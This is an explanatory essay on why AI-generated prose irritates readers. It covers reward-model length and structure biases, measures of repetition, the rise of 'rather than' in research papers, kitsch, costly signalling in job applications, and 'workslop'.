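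If a list nearly always adds to these scores, training a language model on them pushes it towards using lists nearly always, rather than 65.5% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a fixed habit in the model. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which slows this process but doesn't remove the incentive. Adding a paragraph is also much easier than getting a hard question right.

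Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to such features by having GPT-4o rewrite answers so that one feature changed and the rest stayed as similar as possible. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each one.

| Altered answer | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
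|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

People mostly disliked both changes. The reward models favoured the longer answers. They did not favour jargon overall, but they penalised it far less than people did. They also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human verdict on more than half of those pairs. The vagueness result is a little weaker than the others because the researchers judged these pairs themselves, as they thought the questions needed expertise. The reward models chose answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.

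*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) also found that readers like structure. The researchers showed 99 people pairs of fact-checks of similar length, one by a professional and one by a model, without mentioning AI. About 62% preferred the model's, partly because it was focused and orderly. Many readers therefore want some of what critics call formulaic, at least the first few times they see it.

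Developers also score answers against rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should do, and these can reward length, as human raters do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of a rubric's weight went to items that an answer had to include, so the model had little reason to leave anything out. Longer answers satisfied more of these items, and the model's answers grew longer during training.

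### When length is worth having

Reward models should take some account of length, because some questions need long answers and raters are then right to choose the longer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which researchers weakened the link between length and reward. The reward models became less accurate overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on questions where people had preferred the longer answer.

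Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show in *One Bias After Another* that correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. They took school maths problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but usually scored the right one higher once it was padded, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

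Fein and colleagues also tested answers that open with an admission of uncertainty. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it opened with the admission. Adding the admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Cutting such admissions makes a text denser, but when the doubt is real, it also removes some of the text's most useful information.

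*Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that language models used as evaluators can partly tell padding from completeness. Four models judged pairs in which the longer answer had been padded, and pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. Three of the models leaned towards the padded answers, while the fourth, a Claude model, leaned slightly against them. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time.

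It is less clear how much of this remains in ordinary training. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% if length had made no difference. This bias is modest in any one choice, but training repeats the choice many times. Some of the preference may not be bias, since the longest answer may sometimes have been the best.

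Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these biases from reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been padded, made vague or filled with jargon. The models' preference for the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell almost to the human level, and their general quality hardly changed. The length bias therefore seems possible to reduce but hard to remove.

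### Do current models still pad?

Models differ widely in how much they pad their answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that needed only a very short reply. Some were factual questions, some asked for a single line of code, and others were so unclear that the best reply was to ask what the user meant. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many characters each model added to it. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo just named Jupiter, while DeepSeek-V3.2 also described its diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, then added a summary.

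GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the tersest model overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. Capable models can also be brief. GPT-5 had the smallest excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters. The older models in the study by Zhou and colleagues wrote too little, averaging 335 words when asked for about 800.

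The tests by Borisov and colleagues stop at the end of 2025. During 2026, many users began to complain of nearly the opposite problem, prose so compressed that it was hard to follow. Here is an invented example, in the manner of a coding assistant:

> The retry path swallows the auth failure the cache fix surfaced.

A plainer version is "Fixing the cache revealed that some logins were failing. The code that tries again after an error hides those failures." The first version is about half as long, but the reader has to work out that the cache fix surfaced the "auth failure", without a "that" to link the clauses, and that a path can swallow something.

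Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to slower or more effortful reading. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from five smaller ones. All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than people do, and more often gave verbs such as "swallow" inanimate subjects. In chats, most of the nine also stacked three or more nouns more often, put related words further apart and left "that" out of more clauses.

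The human texts were an imperfect comparison because film subtitles stood in for chat. So the researchers also translated each AI sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to restore ordinary wording. The difficult constructions generally became rarer, so plainer alternatives were available. But translation smooths out any distinctive style, including good style, and the study didn't test whether readers found the texts difficult.

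These findings seem to conflict with those of Cekini and colleagues, who found GPT-5.6 Terra's news rewrites more predictable than the originals. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A model rewriting a news story has a finished article to follow, while a model that has been coding for a dozen turns has a long shared context and much to report. Clark and colleagues themselves found smaller effects in essays that models wrote in response to a single prompt.

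The researchers suspect that the compression comes from training on maths and code, where a program can check the result and no person has to understand the explanation. Longer output also costs more and uses up more of the limited text a model can work with. To test part of this, they trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences and penalised it for length. Where the word "that" was optional, even the smallest penalty made the model drop it more than 98% of the time, unless a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. People keep or drop the word depending on the context. The effect spread to similar phrases that had not appeared in training, but mostly not to unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce clipped grammar, but not that this happened in any commercial model.

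Anthropic engineer Jackson Kernion has given a similar account of the company's own models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (IT之家, 2026). He said that models after Claude Opus 4.6 had more training in maths and code and much practice in writing technical explanations for other AI models, so they learned a style that suits readers with far more working memory than people have. He added that the more models are trained this way, the more their training needs to deliberately reward explanations that people find easy to read.

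Anthropic seems to have made some progress with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Clark and colleagues found it lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although only eight of the differences exceeded the margin of error. Kernion liked its writing more than that of any model since Opus 4.6, but did not claim that it was better than 4.6.

AI answers can get longer even as their sentences get shorter. 杨 (2026), in *AI 写作特征减少*, reports figures from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481, or from roughly 37 sentences to 48. Word counts don't show whether the additional sentences are padding or explanation that the earlier model left out.

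## Why a style that pleases once can irritate when it recurs

Readers who compare an AI text with a human one, without knowing which is which, often choose the AI text, as most did with Zhou and colleagues' fact-checks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI assistance narrowed the range of emotion people expressed. The 1,501 writers objected to many of its distortions but still routinely preferred the AI version to their own. Yet many readers say they can't bear AI prose. This is partly because different readers want different things, and perhaps also because one passage is a poor sample of what a regular reader gets.

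### Expert and ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of trained and general readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing, and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers saw unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

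At first the models worked only from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than percentages do. If a share p of readers choose the AI excerpt, their ratio is (p / (1 − p))². A ratio of 0.13, which they describe as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing, means experts chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

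| Readers choosing the AI excerpt | Prompted: closer in style | Prompted: better written | Fine-tuned: closer in style | Fine-tuned: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

General readers liked the AI text, as studies usually find, but experts did not. The experts also agreed far more about quality (a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers), which suggests that they were responding to something in the texts. Their agreement may reflect shared taste as well as skill, since they came from the same writing programmes as the human competitors, though nobody judged their own work.

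The experts came to favor the AI excerpts after the model was fine-tuned. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with high detector scores, and fine-tuning greatly weakened that link. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link, so most of what put the experts off is still unidentified, but it was part of the model's default style, and more training could change it.

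### How researchers measure sameness

A reader can't tell from one excerpt which of its habits will recur in others, so researchers compare many texts. The simplest way is to count repeated word sequences. For example, "It plays a vital role and it plays a vital part" contains eight overlapping four-word sequences. Because "it plays a vital" occurs twice, only seven are distinct, a share of 7/8, or about 0.88.

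In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) calculated this share for about eight million words each of AI and human text, and got 0.69 for the AI text and 0.89 for the human text. The phrase "one of the most", which appears in the first sentence of the Suez paragraph, occurred 2,787 times in the AI text and 870 times in the human text. Some of the difference may come from how the AI collection was made, because answers to the same prompt tend to share phrases. Massaro also compared a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The share was 0.76 for the memoir and 0.99 for the excerpt. "Despite these challenges" appears 16 times in the memoir's roughly 31,000 words.

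Grammar can repeat even when the words change. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) introduced a way to detect this by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A vital role in connecting" and "a useful step towards understanding" share the same template: article, adjective, noun, preposition, verb. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found that 15 of the 50 most common templates in AI-written creative prose were less frequent in comparable human paragraphs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that models use present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. The Suez paragraph has two in four sentences ("offering ships a shorter and more efficient route" and "ensuring smooth and reliable passage").

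A single AI text can still look normal. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), which tested older models, found that human journalists' grammar differs more from one another's than from a model's. A model's grammar resembles an average author's, and this seems odd only when a reader sees it in many articles.

Texts can also share ideas without sharing words or grammar. To measure this, researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar two embeddings are, with a maximum score of 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities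 between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar human answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to zero. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but we don't know how it compares with convergence among human writers. In a test without embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time,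 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt made them more diverse.

### Habits of plot and theme

In longer texts, models also repeat choices about how to tell a story. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with AI stories of roughly 5,000 words. A model inferred a writing prompt from each published story, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote stories from those prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about how each human and AI story was told. The table gives some of the differences.

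| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion comes through bodily sensations and metaphors | 81% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

Narrators in human-written stories explain the theme about half the time, so a single story that does it is unremarkable. A reader notices the pattern only after several stories. If the stories were independent, someone who read ten AI stories would have a 59% chance of finding the theme explained in at least eight, compared with 7% for someone who read ten human stories.

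The human stories were also more varied as a group. Of the six stories written to each prompt, the human one had the most unusual combination of features 58% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The AI stories' habits also went beyond wording. When Russell and colleagues had a model edit clichés and other surface faults out of 278 AI stories, a program that looked only at narrative features still identified them as AI-written almost as well as before.

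The comparison is somewhat biased. An inferred prompt leaves out much of the original story, so the models may have written fewer subplots partly because their prompts didn't mention any. Editors had also worked on the human stories. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cautions that automated measures of diversity can miss distinctions that human readers notice.

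### "Rather than" in research papers

None of these counts shows whether anyone minds the repetition. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied that question for the phrase "X rather than Y" in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They had noticed that they were annoyed by how often the phrase appeared in papers they reviewed in natural language processing (NLP), the research field that language models come from.

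The study compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before AI-assisted writing was common, with 1,821 from 2026. The phrase became about seven times as frequent, rising from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words. In 2019, 36% of papers used it at least once, and in 2026, 94% did. The similar phrases "instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer, so authors had not just started drawing more contrasts of every kind. The form "X, not Y" also rose steeply.

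The researchers then had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts. The figures for Claude and Tülu, a small open model, come from about 45 papers in each column, and the other figures come from 200.

| Writer | Titles from 2019 | Titles from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
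| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The habit is therefore recent, and models from two companies share it. Authors in 2026 used the phrase about as often as Claude does, as we would expect if many of them wrote with such a model, but the figures can't prove that they did.

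To measure annoyance, two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses. They saw each sentence with the ones before and after it, but not its paper or year. They marked a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason. One annotator was annoyed by 1.6% of the random 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 ones. The other was annoyed by none of the 2019 uses and 8.3% of the 2026 ones. Both expected the newer uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase in general, but they couldn't apply that expectation to individual sentences without knowing the dates.

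Small rates add up when a phrase recurs. If each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The median 2026 paper has six uses. If each has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first annotator, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.885⁶, or 52%. Across all the 2026 papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% contain a use that would annoy the first annotator and 42% contain one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1% or fewer in 2019. This increase can happen without readers becoming more sensitive, because each additional use is another chance to annoy them.

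The annotators agreed about the year but not about which sentences were annoying. The first marked 91 uses as annoying and the second marked 66, but they had only 19 in common, compared with about six expected by chance. Each was fairly consistent. When the researchers showed them the same items again without telling them, they gave the same label 76% and 84% of the time. So their dislikes seem to have been stable but different. For example, the first disliked sentences that opened with "Rather than", and the second disliked contrasts between two adjectives.

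The annoying uses were most clearly alike in disparaging the rejected alternative. An invented example is "Our method learns real structure rather than superficial patterns", which praises the author's choice and belittles an option nobody had proposed. GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each sentence presented its two options, on a scale from −2 to +2. The gap between the options averaged 2.2 points in annoying uses and 0.9 in acceptable ones for the first annotator, and 1.6 and 0.9 for the second. In the annoying uses, other people also more often judged the rejected option a straw man, a position no competent researcher would hold, though they agreed poorly on which options were straw men.

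A second predictor of annoyance was disavowal, where authors decline to make a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set that included GPT-written papers, 52% of the disavowals annoyed the first annotator, compared with 9% of the other uses of "rather than". For the second annotator, the figures were 21% and 5%. Neither other typical AI vocabulary nor a second "rather than" in the surrounding text predicted annoyance.

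The model families differed more in tone than in how much they annoyed the first annotator. GPT-6 Sol disparaged the rejected option far more than Claude did, with average gaps of 1.9 and 0.8. In the first drafts, 10% of Claude's uses and 24% of GPT-6 Sol's annoyed the annotator. After the models revised their papers in response to an AI-written review, the rates were 23% for Claude and 16% for GPT-6 Sol. Disavowals account for most of Claude's rise, perhaps because the models were answering a reviewer's complaints about overclaiming. The comparison is tentative because only one person labelled this set and each figure rests on 50 to 90 uses.

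Preference training may have encouraged "rather than". In two collections of human comparisons, an answer containing the phrase had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of being chosen over an answer of the same length without it, or about a 55% and 58% chance if the two were otherwise equal. Four reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of equal length. But the phrase stayed rare in Tülu at every stage of training, including preference training, so preference training alone doesn't produce the habit.

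Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the problem comes from judging one answer at a time. A rater who sees one careful-sounding contrast may reasonably reward it. The same device becomes irritating when it appears eight times in a paper and in nearly every paper someone reads, but a rater comparing two answers can't see that repetition. The researchers had the same problem in their own text, much of which they drafted with Claude, and they removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

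### Easy pleasure and kitsch

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, offer another reason why people can like a text and still find it hollow. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's three criteria for kitsch: it depicts something that reliably stirs a common emotion, uses a conventional form that the audience recognises at once, and adds little to what the audience already associates with the subject.

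Klinge and colleagues argue that training leads models to produce kitsch. Learning to predict the next token favours conventional wording and familiar themes, and preference training favours whatever appeals to most people. They add that a model has no artistic intention, so it has nothing of its own to communicate. This premise is the most disputable, because the person giving the instructions may have something to say. The claim that kitsch is an almost necessary result of training is also hard to reconcile with Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that experts preferred a fine-tuned model to human writers. Klinge and colleagues could reply that an imitation of Han Kang is still kitsch because, like an Eiffel Tower magnet, it gets its appeal from the original.

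The experiment used ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o reduced each story to a premise and wrote a new story from that premise. In one pair, a father loses his daughter through his own negligence. The human version shows him drunk in a playground, screaming her name. In GPT-4o's version, the father clutches her stuffed lion, and by the end he feels "a flicker of resolve" and decides to honour her memory by changing himself.

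The researchers asked 101 people which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more, without saying who wrote them. People who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing chose the AI story as kitschier in 85% of judgments, compared with 71% for those who defined it as easy, instantly accessible writing and 32% for those who defined it as bad art. Whatever their definition, most people enjoyed the AI stories more, preferring them 67% of the time overall.

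People who equated kitsch with ease seemed to like it for that reason. They had an 80% chance of enjoying the AI story more when they found it kitschier, compared with 52% when they found the human story kitschier. This fits the psychological theory that people like things better the more easily they process them, so processing fluency may be pleasant as well as persuasive. The study doesn't show that the pleasure is shallow, because participants reported their enjoyment only once, shortly after reading, and a shallow reward would show up later, in what they remembered or whether they wanted another story.

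### Too much of it, or something wrong with it?

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that AI prose is good enough and that people have simply seen too much of it. The argument has three premises:

1. A typical AI passage is competent and would please a reader who had never seen one.
2. The same habits recur in AI texts, and people now read a lot of AI text.
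3. People tire of anything they meet too often, including good things.

If these are right, the irritation comes from the dose, and any style would become irritating at the same dose.

The first premise fits what general readers say but conflicts with what experts say. The second has decent support. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite estimates that about half of new online articles and blog posts have been mainly AI-generated for more than a year. But this estimate counts published pieces, many of which may have few readers.

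Repetition usually increases liking at first but can later reduce it. *Headlines win elections* summarises research in which the increase was reliable after about ten presentations but sometimes reversed after 30 or more. One explanation, described in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, is that people initially enjoy learning that something is harmless and then get bored with it, perhaps sooner if it is simple. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, liking also tends to rise when people see things repeatedly and rate them afterwards, and to fall when they have to judge them every time. An editor going through AI drafts all day has to judge each one, as in the second case.

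The closest parallel may be a music experiment, *Changing the Tune*. Listeners liked music expressing an emotion less as they heard that emotion more often, from one presentation to eight. Their liking for music expressing a contrasting emotion did not decline. But people may respond to prose differently than to music and pictures, and none of these experiments used AI text.

The rival explanation also has three premises:

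1. The flaws are there on the first reading: clichés, spelled-out morals, contrasts with positions nobody holds.
2. Inexperienced readers overlook or forgive them, partly because easy text is pleasant.
3. With practice, readers learn to see them.

If so, the irritation is a correct judgment that took time to develop, and an equal amount of better prose would not cause it.

The best evidence for this view is that Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts disliked the prompted excerpts in a blind comparison. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a finding that people who use models daily for writing identify AI non-fiction well, although recognising a style isn't the same as finding fault with it. The experts may also have read a lot of AI text, in which case overexposure could explain their dislike.

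The "rather than" study is evidence against the simplest version of overexposure. Both annotators had met the phrase constantly by 2026, and if that had spoiled it for them, the 2019 uses should have annoyed them too, but those uses hardly ever did. Overexposure could still apply to something narrower than the phrase, such as the disparaging contrast, which also became more common. The flaws can't be very obvious if two experienced reviewers mostly object to different sentences. The evidence on whether irritation builds up with exposure is mixed. One annotator felt more and more irritated as the labelling went on, but marked uses as annoying at a roughly constant rate within each session, though that rate was higher in a later session.

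Readers could also be irritated partly because they know or suspect that a machine wrote the text, although authorship labels did not reliably change ratings of short stories in *Know Your Author* (2026).

### An experiment that could separate them

The two explanations predict different things in several situations.

| Situation | If people have seen too much of it | If the prose is flawed |
|---|---|---|
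| Skilled readers who have seen almost no AI text | Like it about as much as others do | Dislike it at once |
| Weeks of reading one good but repetitive human style | Come to find it irritating | Stay content for longer |
| The same flaws in unfamiliar wording | Find it fresh | Are still irritated |
| Several months without AI text | Mind it less | Mind it as much as before |

To test them, researchers could randomly assign people to read the news every day for a month in one of three forms: default AI prose, prose that is just as repetitive but whose habits editors consider sound, or articles by many different writers. All three would have the same facts and length. A fourth group would read the varied articles and get an hour's lesson from an editor on the flaws of AI prose. At the start and end of the month, everyone would rate new, unlabelled passages in each style, along with AI passages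 reworded to remove the familiar phrases but keep the flaws.

If the first two groups came to dislike the styles they had been reading to the same degree, exposure would be enough to explain the irritation. If the second group stayed content while the first came to dislike even the reworded passages, the flaws would matter more than exposure. The lesson would show whether people can learn to dislike the prose without reading it for a month.

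The experiment would need a fifth group, whose editor taught them with equal confidence to look out for harmless habits, such as starting sentences with "But". If those readers came to dislike the harmless habits just as much, a change of opinion after the first lesson would be weak evidence that the prose was bad, because people can learn to be annoyed by even harmless habits once someone points them out.

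## When the reader works harder than the writer

Some readers object to AI text because they suspect it will take them longer to read than it took anyone to write, even when they find nothing wrong with its style.

Oxide, an American computer company, makes the case in RFD 576, a policy on language models that it wrote for its staff and made public. (RFD stands for "request for discussion", and Willison (2025) credits this one to Bryan Cantrill.) With the last step spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

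1. Writing a text normally takes more work than reading it.
2. Readers can therefore assume that the writer has thought about the subject and probably checked what they wrote.
3. A language model removes most of the work of writing.
4. Readers can no longer make that assumption, so they must check the text themselves or stop reading.

Oxide is most concerned about readers who get stuck. They can normally assume that the writer understood the idea, so it is worth struggling with. Oxide calls this arrangement "a social contract of sorts". With generated prose, they may be struggling with a passage that nobody has understood, including the person who sent it. Johanna Larsson goes further in *The social contract of writing*, arguing that a writer who uses a model breaks the contract even if the text is correct and well researched.

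In February 2026, "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read") became a popular name for the refusal to read such text. It is modeled on the older "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces the term to a 2024 joke on the social network Mastodon. It caught on after a developer used it in a Threads post about an AI safety researcher's long resignation letter. Two days later, a programmer who goes by Sid published a blog post called "ai;dr". Landymore, in *There’s a Grim New Expression*, quotes the post's central question: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?" By March, Macquarie Dictionary (2026) had the term on its list of words to watch.

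The blog post *Generating words?* objects to prose that takes 30 seconds to prompt and ten minutes to read, but not to prose that takes 15 seconds to prompt and 15 seconds to skim. The blogger now starts skimming long posts after two paragraphs, unless they already trust the writer not to use a model. So people who wrote every word themselves lose readers too. Samsonov (2026), in *AI hypervigilance is now an omnipresent cognitive load for your users*, argues that AI has shifted effort from producers to users, who must constantly judge whether what they are looking at is real.

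### What an expensive letter proves

The theory of costly signals explains why polished prose used to be evidence of competence. It goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are able, and being taken for an able applicant is worth $150. An able applicant needs two hours to write a polished letter that fits the job, because they understand the work. A less able one needs eight hours to write something as good. If everyone values an hour at $30, the letter costs the able $60 and the less able $240. Only the able send it, because they come out $90 ahead while the less able would lose $90. The employer can safely assume that anyone who sends such a letter is able.

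Now anyone can have a model write the letter in ten minutes, at a cost of $5. Everyone sends one, so only half of the polished letters come from able applicants. If the value of sending one falls in proportion, to $75, each applicant comes out $70 ahead by sending it. That leaves able applicants $20 worse off than before and less able ones $70 better off. Nobody wants to go back to a plain letter, because the employer would probably take it as a bad sign.

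The employer could learn from the original letter because it cost the two groups different amounts. If it had cost everyone $60, everyone would have sent it, and the employer could not have told who was able. Making people work harder for its own sake, such as by requiring handwritten letters, would therefore not restore that information.

Able applicants may still stand out by doing more. Suppose the employer also accepts a sample project, and with a model's help each page costs an able applicant $5 and a less able one $10. A 16-page project would cost the able applicant $80 and the less able one $160, which is more than the $150 the less able applicant stands to gain. The employer can tell them apart again, but able applicants now spend more than the $60 their letters used to cost, and someone has to read 16 pages. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches this result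 in a formal model, where ability can stay fully visible but takes more output to prove. The model also includes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, but employers can supervise only a limited number of trials.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

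The researchers had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The researchers measured effort as the time between opening the job description and applying.

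In the table, the later figures in the first two rows cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release, while those in the last four rows cover only jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Median time spent applying | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
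| Value of a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

The dollar values come from a statistical model of whom employers hired, given each applicant's price, reputation, country and response speed. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Later, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. The effect of each point on hiring fell even more, by almost two-thirds, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points.

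Before ChatGPT, employers rewarded applications tailored to the job, but Galdin and Silbert found no reliable sign that they rewarded the other four criteria, including clear English. So employers seem to have valued evidence that the applicant had read the job description and thought about it. Oxide says readers used to assume something similar about writers.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers tended to score higher on the proposals they spent longer on, and those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, scores no longer predicted five-star work. The time spent on a proposal still predicted it, but employers can't see that time. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, and the ones that took longer scored lower.

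Employers also had much more to read after ChatGPT, as the proposals for an average job grew from about 2,600 words in total to 6,900. At the pace that Cekini and colleagues' program predicted for AI-written news, reading them all would take 27 minutes instead of 10. The median applicant's time on a proposal fell to 26 seconds, about as long as it takes to read the average one. Hurried reading may therefore explain some of the drop in the value of a good proposal, even if employers trusted proposals as much as before. The estimates cover only applications that employers probably looked at, but employers may not have read those closely.

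As proposals became less useful, employers gave more weight to freelancers' reputations. Vaccari cites a study by Cui and colleagues that also found employers turning to work histories. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since they have no history, and they sent about a fifth of the later applications. It may not help employers much either, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else visible about a freelancer, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

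The researchers modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without proposals to see what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tend to have higher costs, and without a proposal to justify their price, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for worse work.

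These results describe a market where employers give proposals no weight, but real employers still gave them some in 2024. The simulation also infers people's ability from their prices and the time they spent applying, so the 19% figure depends on the model being right about why people put effort into proposals. The evidence that proposals lost value is stronger because it comes directly from hiring decisions.

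### Polished work that someone else has to finish

AI-generated text can also shift work from one colleague to another. In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published research on "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review*. As MacLellan (2025) reports, they defined it as AI-generated work content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", the researchers write in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, because the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it.

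BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half of employees said receiving it annoyed them, and that about half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable.

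BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who received workslop, because 4,000 people at $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year. The average across all employees is about $74 a month.

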